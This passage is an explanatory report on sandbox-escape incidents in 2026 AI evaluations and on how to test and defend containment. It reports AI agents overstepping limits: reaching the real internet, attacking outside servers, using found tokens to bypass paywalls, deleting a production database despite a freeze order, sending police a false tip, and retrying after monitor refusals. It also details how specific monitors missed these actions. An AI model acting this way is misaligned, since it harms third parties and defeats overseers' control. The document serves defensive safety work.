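The cases can't settle the wider dispute because they became public only after something had gone wrong. A developer whose careful habits prevented an accident had nothing to disclose, and one that had the same faults but was lucky may not know about them. The political scientist Scott Sagan met a similar problem when he compared the two theories in a 1993 book on the safety of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record and concluded that the evidence favoured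 Perrow's theory.

### Containment failure in AI risk models

Before 2026, researchers who modelled containment failure were mostly thinking of much more powerful systems. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a disaster caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. The disaster occurs only if six conditions all hold, including a failure of containment.

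That branch depends on two further events, a failure of the limits on the AI's ability to improve itself and a failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first join these events with "or", but their next sentence implies "and". If each event had an independent 10% chance, an OR gate would give a probability of 19% and an AND gate 1%. Elsewhere in the tree, they labelled a gate "AND/OR?" because they were unsure which type was right.

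Barrett and Baum also list two ways in which the containment of a superintelligence can fail: the developers may not use any, or the AI may escape. They suggest that developers might not use containment because they can't, think it wouldn't work, or want the AI to gain power. Developers who wrongly believe that containment is in force, as Anthropic and Irregular did, don't fit either case well. Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain.

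*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It treats accidental cases as a separate category and sorts them by how fast and tightly coupled events are, and by how deeply AI is built into society's infrastructure.

| | AI less deeply embedded | AI deeply embedded |
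|---|---|---|
| Fast and tightly coupled | Cascade event | Emergent autonomous dynamics |
| Slower and more loosely coupled | Sub-loss of control | Slow capture |

Gruetzemacher uses "cascade event" to mean a failure that spreads among many AI systems too quickly for people to stop it, much like a sudden stock market crash. "Emergent autonomous dynamics" are similar but involve systems that society already depends on. "Slow capture" is a gradual loss of human control over years, as people come to rely on AI and forget how to manage without it.

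The January run was a cascade in the ordinary sense, because one fault enabled another, but it involved a single agent and ended when its budget ran out. It belongs under "sub-loss of control", which covers failures of oversight that people can easily reverse.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing circuit breakers in advance. These are automatic cut-offs, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. If the breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect. In January, a broken stop command in Anthropic's harness left the agent running instead.

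He reserves a gradually escalating response for AI systems that deliberately resist control. He reasons that an accident ends once people separate the systems involved, while an adversary adapts. The agents of 2026 don't fit neatly into either category. The openings were accidental, but an agent that loses one route may look for another. Mythos 5 did this in some replays after a line of output clearly showed that it had reached the real internet.

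Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He argues that the response should still work even when both are poor, and that catastrophes may be easier to detect than smaller incidents. But an automatic breaker needs a signal to set it off, and Irregular's open network raised no alarm for months.

Other recent work classifies failures without estimating how often they will happen. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, placed three incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2 of its Loss of Control Risk Schema. Gruetzemacher's stricter definition would probably exclude one of the three, AISI's incident, because AISI regained control within an hour of the alert.

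Sienicki and Sienicki trace possible paths from a local failure to a global catastrophe and argue that each step needs its own evidence. Engineers often score failure modes for frequency and ease of detection, but Sienicki and Sienicki assign no such scores. They describe danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit. They also reject any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability and access, because different paths depend on different factors. This objection does not rule out the calculation for the January run, which follows a single known path.

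Researchers have begun to measure the steps that depend on the agent. Jha and colleagues measured how often agents act unsafely after an ordinary error, and Anthropic's reruns show how often a model continues an attack from a given point. Nobody has good figures for the steps that depend on infrastructure, such as how often a supposedly closed sandbox has a route out, how often a stop command fails, or how many such failures share a cause. Anthropic and Irregular have reported how many runs ended in harm, or roughly what fraction did. To estimate the missing numbers, they would also need to report how many environments they inspected and how many of those had an opening that no agent had yet used.

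## Testing a boundary before and after it is used

The owner of a sandbox can test whether it has a route out, even if failure rates across the industry are unknown. Most of the checks are simple, and they appear below in roughly the order an operator would run them.

### Comparing the settings with the intention

Nobody can tell whether a sandbox's settings are right until someone has written down what the agent should be able to reach. In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on training and testing highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks operators to define the intended boundary and scope for each agent. Anthropic has asked outside organisations to verify the configuration before every evaluation when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

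The comparison reveals wrong settings, such as a network rule that an engineer loosened for an update and forgot to restore. If the customer and the supplier write the statement together, it can also reveal a misunderstanding between them, which was one of Anthropic's two explanations for the open network at Irregular.

A faulty intention will pass this check, as AISI's outdated decision to allow open internet access would have done.

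### Trying every way out

Settings can be correct and still have no effect. One user of Claude Code left its list of permitted domains empty, which the documentation said would block all network access. The user's account, *allowedDomains*, reports that the sandbox then allowed connections to any server on the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes the same bug in Anthropic's sandboxing tool.

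Anthropic fixed the bug, which has a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. That low score would mislead anyone who relied on the tool to keep a hacking exercise offline, because the network limit may be the only thing protecting outsiders.

A tester can only catch this kind of fault by attempting connections from inside the sandbox. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) includes 51 scripted checks for environments that run untrusted code. Eight of them try to communicate with the outside, for example by fetching a web page, looking up a domain name, sending an email or uploading a file to cloud storage. All eight attempts should fail in an offline exercise.

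A thorough tester would run the checks on the agent's own machine and repeat them on every machine the agent might break into, using any credentials available there. In the research model's run at Irregular, the practice targets had the open connection, so a test from the agent's starting point could have missed it. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during its exercise.

A broken test script can make an open network look closed, because its connections fail either way. The tester can guard against this by also trying a connection that should work, such as the link to the model's own service. Google's documentation for its sandboxing software recommends a related test, in which the permitted program runs as it would in production and the tester looks for anything the sandbox wrongly blocks. Such a fault can break the agent's task, and agents tend to search more widely when their tasks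 break.

If the agent is allowed some internet access, the tester should try to change things on each permitted service as well as read them. For a read-only web tool, the tester could set up a small website that saves text from GET requests, then see whether the tool can leave a message there. OpenAI might have found the weakness behind the German wiki episode this way.

Testers also need to try indirect ways around a boundary. To block unwanted actions, Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of its web-reading tools, but Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models got around the limits with free link-shortening services. A tester who tried only an overlong address would have concluded that the limit worked.

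### Checking invented names

The next check is whether any invented name in the exercise also belongs to something real. Irregular now recommends repeating this check before each run.

The search should cover similar names as well as exact matches. In a case reported by Irregular, one model strayed to a website whose name only resembled the fictional company's and found credentials that somebody had posted publicly. The search should also include the places where an agent is likely to look, such as package registries and code-sharing sites. In the PyPI case, the dangerous name was unclaimed, so a tester should also treat an unregistered name as a warning.

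Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".example" and ".test", so that nobody can register names under them. Using these endings would prevent collisions with real domains, but it would also make the target obviously fake to the model, which designers of realistic exercises try to avoid. The supplier could instead register a realistic name and keep control of it.

### Confirming that the task is solvable

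Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. The most direct way to do this is to carry out a known solution in the same environment.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent must get out of a container. They wrote a script that solved each task and gave it to the model to run, which checked both the task and the harness.

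The person or script carrying out the solution must also follow the prompt's written rules. AISI's faulty tasks would have passed a purely technical check, but a tester who followed those rules would have noticed the contradiction.

A solvable task can also break during the run. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models much longer runs, some agents crashed their own sandboxes. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 failed attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Across the newer models, the median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript.

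Those crashes left the agents unable to do anything else. The January run at Irregular was more dangerous because the agent broke only its target and kept all its tools. The harness should therefore keep checking the target during a run and end the run if the target stops responding.

### Trying the stop command

A stop command can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because successful runs rarely use it. The tester should issue it from inside a trial run, exactly as an agent would, and confirm that no process continues afterwards. The tester should also trigger the controls a person would use and any automatic time or token limit, and make the same check each time.

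Testing the command under bad conditions also helps. A command that works at the start of a healthy run may fail when the target is down or another command is stuck, which is when an agent is most likely to need it. A test with the target down would almost certainly have exposed Anthropic's broken abort command.

### Repeating the checks after each change

A passing result applies only to the environment the tester examined. New software, a new task, a different supplier or a stronger model can make an old result unreliable. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes verifying containment before agents resume work after an incident. According to The Vanguard USA, this means confirming that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms function.

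Checks that a script can run should not wait until after an incident. Even with Irregular's short deadlines, a script could test the connections and the stop command at the start of every session. People would then have more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether an invented name is too close to a real one.

### Breaking one part on purpose

In fault injection, a tester deliberately breaks one component to see whether the others still work, whereas the earlier checks all examine parts that are supposed to be working. Netflix popularized the idea in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's own servers so that engineers would build services that could survive the loss.

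Netflix did this to live systems. A tester who deliberately weakens an agent's confinement needs a second boundary around the whole experiment. A test based on the January run could work as follows:

1. The tester puts a copy of the exercise inside a second sandbox with no internet connection. Decoy servers in the outer sandbox answer any attempt to reach the internet and record it.
2. A script plays the agent for several hundred turns, and then the tester shuts down the practice target.
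3. The script tries all eight kinds of outside communication from every machine it can reach, then issues the stop command.
4. The tester repeats this 20 times, and then runs the exercise with the real model.

The environment passes only if, in all 20 scripted runs, the decoys record no connection, the harness ends the run within a minute of the stop command, and a person receives an alert within that minute. It also fails if a decoy records any connection during the runs with the real model. The tester records separately whether the model asked to stop, because that is information about the model rather than the environment.

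Irregular's January exercise would have failed this test even if the tester had broken only the target, because the network and the stop command already had faults. Fault injection is therefore particularly good at finding latent faults, including ones the tester has not thought of.

Breaking safeguards one at a time will not find every dangerous combination of failures. Six safeguards have 15 possible pairs of failures, and the tester can start with pairs that could share a cause, such as two controls that read the same settings file. The tester might also forget to repair what they broke, which is a good reason to work on a copy and rerun the ordinary checks on the original.

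Anthropic has added a related test to its checks on new models, a capture-the-flag exercise deliberately misconfigured to have no solution within the permitted scope. The exercise tests whether the model stays within that scope, so its results don't show whether the network or the stop command in another company's exercise works.

### What a clean record proves

If a team completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

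| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The last column uses Irregular's upper limit for its incident rate, and shows that even 3,000 full simulations would probably have revealed nothing.

The trials must also resemble real use. Irregular's incidents usually happened late in a run, so 3,000 runs that end after 20 turns would provide almost no evidence about them. The limit applies only to the model, prompt, network and set of names that the team tested. If the team changes any of these in a way that could affect confinement, it has to start counting again.

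Nor do 3,000 runs from one sandbox template count as independent trials for a fault in the template itself.

Teams can learn more from the same number of runs by counting unexpected network connections, which are more common than break-ins. A break-in requires an opening, an agent that finds it and an outside target with weak defences, but a single unexpected connection is enough to show that the network is open.

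One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit only slightly, to about 0.16%. But an operator who reports that figure and carries on has missed the point of the test, because somebody can probably find and fix the cause of the failure.

### Asking the model to look for openings

Scripts test only the escape routes their writers thought of. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it, since escaping an ordinary container may be easier for an agent than finding a subtle flaw in a well-made program. The environment's protections therefore need continuous testing against the agents they are meant to contain.

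Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test help test the sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration without running anything. The partner then tells it to try to get out, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the whole exercise. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends probing the sandbox at length before the first run.

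OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more continuous testing, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Testing for contact between agents is a sensible addition, because OpenAI's agents had built message boards for themselves. The US agencies recommend using AI for such tests only where actions outside the scope could not harm critical systems.

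If the partner uses an outer sandbox to block internet access, the model can still discover that the inner sandbox is open. The test would miss this fault if the partner instead closed the inner sandbox's own network during the test and reopened it afterwards.

A probe may also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. In Marchand and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 initially refused 4 of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using its full budget, while Claude Opus 4.5 always continued to the limit. The researchers also found that success rose steadily as they gave models more text to work with, and they warn that failure at one budget does not rule out a weakness. A partner needs to know how hard the model tried before treating its failure as evidence that the sandbox is secure.

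Having a model look for a way out can miss many accidental faults. The task does not require the model to report that the stop command is broken, that a target will switch itself off after 24 hours, or that a stranger might register the fictional company's name next month. The model may also overlook a boundary that is too wide, because the instructions don't make using a permitted website seem like an escape. The tester has to ask about these faults separately.

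### Benchmarks and scores for sandboxes

SandboxEscapeBench is the closest published work to fault injection for agents. It plants known weaknesses in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. It tells the agent to get out of the container, but usually not which weakness is present. At first, large models easily escaped through common misconfigurations. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level and in none at the two hardest levels. About two months after the benchmark's release, Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

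These results measure whether a determined agent can use a deliberately planted weakness. They don't show how often operators create such weaknesses by mistake, or how often an agent with an ordinary task would find one. The benchmark is also now so easy that it can't distinguish between the strongest models.

Its development produced better evidence about accidents. The researchers read transcripts of successful runs and found that models had used four unintended routes to the flag. Two relied on default login details that nobody had changed. Specialists had left all four routes open in an environment they built specifically to study confinement.

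SandboxEval comes closer to measuring accidental faults, although Rabin and colleagues present it as a defence against malicious code. Its checks show whether an action is possible, which doesn't depend on whether the action is malicious or accidental. When the researchers tried it on an installation of Dyff, an open-source system for assessing AI, most protections worked as intended, but the checks revealed environment variables (settings that programs can read, which sometimes include passwords) that needed further investigation.

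Rashidi's survey describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published on GitHub. A language model suggested ways around each list, and the researchers tried the workarounds in a sandbox. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. The test measured resistance to attack, but it is also relevant to accidents, because an agent whose command is refused may rephrase it to finish its job. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare different kinds of isolation on a shared benchmark.

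The most ambitious scoring scheme is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an introduction by its creator, georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network access, credentials, control of destructive actions, and records of what happened. Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4. A 1 means a program can ignore the limit, a 3 means the kernel enforces it, and a 4 means the thing to be protected is not there. A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely the owner can adjust the limit.

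Scoring each layer separately is useful because a strong layer can hide a weak one. E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines, scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, which the agent can read freely. The taxonomy's creator calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials "a false sense of security". The PocketOS deletion shows the danger of exposed credentials.

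The scheme has a more basic weakness as a measure of accidental faults. A strength score indicates how hard a limit is to bypass when it is in force, but most of the accidents of 2026 happened because a limit was absent or too permissive. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation. Anyone who scored Anthropic's tool from its documentation before the company fixed the empty-list bug would have credited it with a network limit that wasn't working.

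The taxonomy includes a program that tests a sandbox directly, and running it is the better way to use the taxonomy. Even then, the result applies only to one installation on one day. TechRadar identifies two further gaps: no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and the score for records does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The second gap is important because Irregular had logs of its incidents for months.

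The creator recommends combining products by choosing the one with the highest score at each layer. This is a reasonable way to choose products, but it assumes they do not interfere with each other or fail for the same reason, so an operator would still have to test the combination.

### Searching transcripts afterwards

Searching old transcripts also tests the boundary, but it can only find a fault after an agent has encountered it. Anthropic's two searches show that the results depend heavily on where the searchers look.

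The first review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent search the material instead of examining everything in the same systematic way. The agent missed the set of transcripts that included the January run.

The second search traded precision for coverage. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them (about 2%) to Claude for review.

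Two stages are necessary because, when real cases are rare, reviewing every transcript produces too many false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, reviewing all 481 million would produce about 481,000 false alarms for people to check, while reviewing only the 9.2 million that pass the first stage would produce about 9,200. However, the second stage can't catch any case that the first stage discards. A looser first stage misses fewer cases but leaves more transcripts to review.

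Anthropic's search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that its filter was loose enough. But four incidents make a small test, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than an unfamiliar one would be. A stricter test would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

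The results of a search also depend on what the searchers count as a finding. Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity, which did not rule out milder ones. In October, it described several milder cases, including one in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. In tests where internet access is normal, contact with an outside address is a poor warning sign, so the search needs another way to identify harmful actions.

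Near misses are worth finding too. In August, Anthropic examined recent internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. It has not published how many there were, although that number would be a better measure of the state of its sandboxes than the number of break-ins. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring about harm, but it doesn't show whether any of METR's sandboxes had an unused opening.

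Better records would make such searches easier. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" so that a customer can later find out whether its runs used a faulty configuration. At Irregular, a receipt that listed only the intended settings would have recorded the network as closed, because both companies believed it was. If each run had also recorded the result of a connection test from inside the sandbox, Anthropic could have identified every connected run without reading transcripts.

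## Defences and the faults each one stops

Some faults will get past every check, so operators also need defences that limit the harm afterwards. Most of the ones AI developers and testers adopted in 2026 are old ideas in computer security. Each one blocks a particular step in the sequence that leads to harm and may do nothing about the other steps. For example, a closed network would have made the January run harmless, but PocketOS could not have closed its network in the same way because its agent had to reach Railway to do its job.

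### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

An operator can control egress by listing what to forbid or what to allow. The two lists may let through the same traffic at first, but an allowlist blocks everything else by default, which exposes many mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. If an engineer leaves a needed address off the allowlist, the agent's download fails and somebody complains. Leaving an address off a list of forbidden ones gives the agent access without anyone noticing.

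The filter has to run outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights could change a filter inside it. It also has to cover every machine the agent might take over, including the practice targets. Temporary exceptions need an expiry time. In the invented hotel case, an exception that expired at the end of the day would have closed the network in March when the engineer forgot to.

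Anthropic now asks outside organisations to block internet access by default when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should allow outside connections only to the service that runs the model. Anthropic made a similar change to its own computing clusters as part of a security effort that began in April 2026, but that effort did not cover Irregular's machines.

If a task needs software packages, the operator can keep copies of them on a server inside the boundary. The agent then never contacts PyPI, and a request for a package that doesn't exist fails. However, the package server becomes part of the boundary and needs the same care as the rest of it. OpenAI's models reached the internet in July through a flaw in a service of this kind.

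### Keeping keys where the agent cannot read them

An agent can use a service without holding the key to it. The agent sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns only the reply. Because the key never enters the sandbox, the agent can't copy it, publish it or try it on a different service. Anthropic asks its external testers to keep the keys to its models out of the test environment.

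The proxy has to limit requests as well as hide the key. If PocketOS had moved its Railway token to a proxy that forwarded every request, the agent could still have asked Railway to delete the storage volume, and the proxy would have supplied a valid key. To stop the deletion, the proxy would have had to forward only changes to web addresses, which was the token's purpose.

This defence covers the operator's own keys, but some websites give working keys to any visitor. Search Engine Journal reports that Mythos 5 found access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers. The model used them to query the map's server for public data that normally costs money. In another case, it found that a state agency's dashboard issues a token to any visitor, and used one to query the database without paying. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security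 Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Claude got past a paywall to reach public voter counts from the state of Georgia, which may be the same case.

### Separating live systems and narrowing permissions

Two databases are separate only if no single token gives access to both. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its token worked across the whole Railway account. Separation is stronger when the staging environment has its own account, its own tokens and no network route to the live system, so that an agent that tries a live address gets an error message.

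A copied folder should contain the data itself, with no links to the original files. A tester can check this by changing a file in the copy and seeing whether the original changes too. A practice form is safe only if the agent can't open the real one.

Separation cannot protect the live system from changes that people move into it on purpose. Someone has to move the agent's repair into production, and a faulty start-up step can go with it. A second person should review the work at that point.

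Some agents have to work on live systems, where narrow permissions limit the damage. The operator can give the agent its own identity and restrict it to one system, the operations its task requires, and the duration of the task. Amazon's engineers let Kiro act with their own permissions, which were broader than expected because of a misconfigured role. An agent with permission only to change settings could not have deleted the environment and rebuilt it. A separate identity also makes it possible to tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer made a change.

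Permissions accumulate unless somebody removes them. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

Even correctly set permissions can allow harm. Haiku 4.5 needed no special access to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, because anyone could use the tip form.

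### Confirming or delaying irreversible actions

A confirmation step makes a service hold a risky request until a person approves it. The service has to enforce this on every route a request can take. Railway protected deletions made through its website, but the agent used the API.

The person approving an action also needs to know what it will do. A request to delete a volume is almost useless if it gives only a long serial number. Knowing that the volume holds the live database and its backups gives the person a reason to refuse. Operators should request approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, since people who see too many requests approve nearly all of them.

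A delay before permanent deletion can replace the approval or add to it. The service hides the deleted data but keeps it for a fixed period, such as the 48 hours Railway now applies to deletions through its API. This works even if the approver was careless, as long as somebody notices the loss in time. The customer may still have an outage until the service restores the data.

Neither measure fits messages well. A delay on deletions doesn't help once a tip has reached the police or an email has reached a stranger. The operator has to hold the message before it goes out, and that requires knowing which step sends it. In the test where Haiku 4.5 expected another confirmation page, the model had not identified that step.

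### Stopping a run from inside and outside

An agent needs a way to end a task it finds impossible or out of bounds, and the operator needs a way to end the run without the agent's help. In January, the agent's request to end the task depended on a misconfigured harness, and nobody outside stepped in.

A safer design sends both kinds of request to a small separate program outside the sandbox. This program can shut down the machine, cut its network connection and cancel its keys. It also shuts everything down if the harness stops sending a regular signal, so a harness crash ends the run. If the harness keeps sending the signal but fails to act on stop requests, those requests would still need to reach the program without going through the harness.

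Stopping the machine doesn't remove what the agent has left elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with outside network services and used one to make its server reachable from the internet. According to OpenAI, the infrastructure behind that server was gone once AISI's evaluation ended. Mythos 5's files and messages on GitHub stayed there until AISI and GitHub removed them. Operators therefore need a record of the accounts an agent has opened and the messages it has sent, so they know what to clean up.

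The inside command works only if the agent chooses to use it, and replays suggest that agents are less likely to quit once they have committed to another plan. The outside command works at any stage, but a person or program has to notice that something is wrong.

### Blocking a call before it runs

A live monitor checks each tool call the model proposes before the harness runs it. The monitor, which may be a program with fixed rules or a second model, compares the call with the scope of the exercise. The harness runs the call if it is acceptable and discards it otherwise.

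Defences differ in what they do after blocking an action. In August 2026, Anthropic began using a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects any of these, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's automated reviewer, called auto mode, gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do.

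Ending the run is safer when an agent is likely to look for another route, but a single false alarm then stops the work. Auto mode doesn't end the run after a single alarm, which suits a programmer who wants the job finished but gives a persistent agent more chances to find a way out.

If a model in training earns a high score whenever the monitor misses a forbidden action, it may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this, but gives no details.

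A live monitor can stop harm from faults that nobody predicted, because it reacts to what the agent is about to do. In an offline exercise, it can halt the run at the first connection to a public address. Tests that allow internet access need a monitor that can tell harmful activity from permitted activity.

### Writing the scope as an instruction

The models in Anthropic's incidents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model has access by mistake, the old sentence is false but the new instruction still applies, although the model may not follow it.

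With the old wording, a model could explain a reply from a website as part of a simulation, and in two of the three main incidents it did. If the prompt instead says that the model should not access the internet, a reply means the model has broken that instruction, whether or not the page is real.

An instruction also stays correct when the network is misconfigured, because the person writing the prompt can say what the agent may do without knowing whether a firewall works. Anthropic asks for the prompt to name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, so that an agent can't treat a system as allowed just because nobody mentioned it.

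The instruction could hint that the internet is available, which might help a model inclined to disobey. But the old wording hid the open connection only until a model tried it, and several did. A prompt can also ask the model to stop and report any outside connection, which would make an accidental discovery useful to the operator.

The evidence that explicit limits work is good but indirect. An operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, but the note appeared close to the decision. The reminders to Mythos 5 worked less well when they were further from the decision.

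An instruction cannot replace a technical barrier, because it works only if the model understands it, remembers it and follows it. Lemkin's agent deleted his database despite a freeze he had ordered eleven times. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to have tried to follow its instruction to stop before the final submission, but misjudged which submission was final. A blocked connection would have prevented both actions. After its own incident, AISI wrote that good containment should not rely on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

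If a barrier has a hole and the agent hasn't been told to stay inside, the agent has no reason to think that going through the hole is wrong.

### Replaying the incidents past the monitors

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents to find out which ones would have helped. It did not do this for the January case.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
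|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught reliably | Caught reliably | Caught reliably |
| Release classifiers against hacking | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor that also read the reasoning | Missed: flagged about 1% of actions | Caught | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

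The live blocking monitors gave the best result, but the test was easy in one important respect, because Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour. Catching the cases that inspired them is a minimum requirement, and is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

The release classifiers come with Anthropic's public models to stop people from using the models for attacks. The classifiers for three models triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic then tested the classifiers on the models' actions alone. Each one flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

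That result is reassuring about public use but is of little help to testers. A classifier that blocks practice attacks as well as real ones would stop nearly every legitimate test, so it would have prevented these incidents only because the tests could not have run.

Auto mode looks more selective, and Anthropic judged that it would have caught two of the three incidents. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was refused again. Anthropic believes auto mode would still have stopped Mythos 5 because the changes were simple, but it did too few reruns to know how often the model would get through.

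By contrast, the research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked so little that it might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

The percentage of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of protection by itself. A monitor that blocked 7% of actions at random and ended the run at the first block would have about a 97% chance of stopping the run within 50 actions. Auto mode's refusals were presumably not random, and some may have come while the model was attacking its proper target. Judging a monitor requires knowing whether it reacts before the first real harm and what happens after it reacts.

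The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to find unusually reckless behaviour. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted. It caught the research model's case, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

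Reading the model's reasoning can still reveal a plan before the model acts. A monitor should also judge the actions separately, using evidence the model didn't write, such as network logs. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor more robust and has meanwhile added another classifier aimed at incidents like these.

Live blocking did similarly well in a later test. Anthropic tried its detection and blocking tools on the cases in its October report, and they stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. These cases were more varied, with web forms and access tokens as well as break-ins, but Anthropic again knew them beforehand.

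METR, an outside reviewer, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Its review, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

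The blogger thezvi summarised METR's review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. That is accurate, but the questions about method matter more for confinement than the finding of low risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, the protection will weaken as they improve unless the monitoring gets better. METR was assessing a claim about July, before the new blocking monitors, so its doubts do not show that those monitors fail, but they are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to test the monitors.

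### What the organisations changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By 31 August, its internal tests and outside tests of its unreleased models had resumed under new rules. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by then, but some remained paused pending human review or a better classifier.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers require a closed network, keys kept outside the sandbox, an explicit scope, checks before each evaluation and continuous monitoring. The monitor must be given the scope, watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes beyond the scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules. Customers who use its models with the normal safeguards are exempt, and the company was still preparing separate guidance for partners who have Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

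AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas cyber tests previously had it by default. The institute is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These changes closely match the faults in AISI's own incident, which included task prompts that ruled out the intended solution.

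Irregular disabled the exercise with the unsafe name, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The team is a sensible response, because in this incident a supplier and its customer shared a false belief. But in its August account, Irregular left the central question, when a test should have internet access, to a future white paper.

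In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. The review also covered credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test and incident reporting. The announcement contained fewer firm rules than Anthropic published later that month. OpenAI said it would bring together other developers, testers and national institutes to develop shared practices, which would help suppliers such as Irregular that might otherwise face different rules from each customer.

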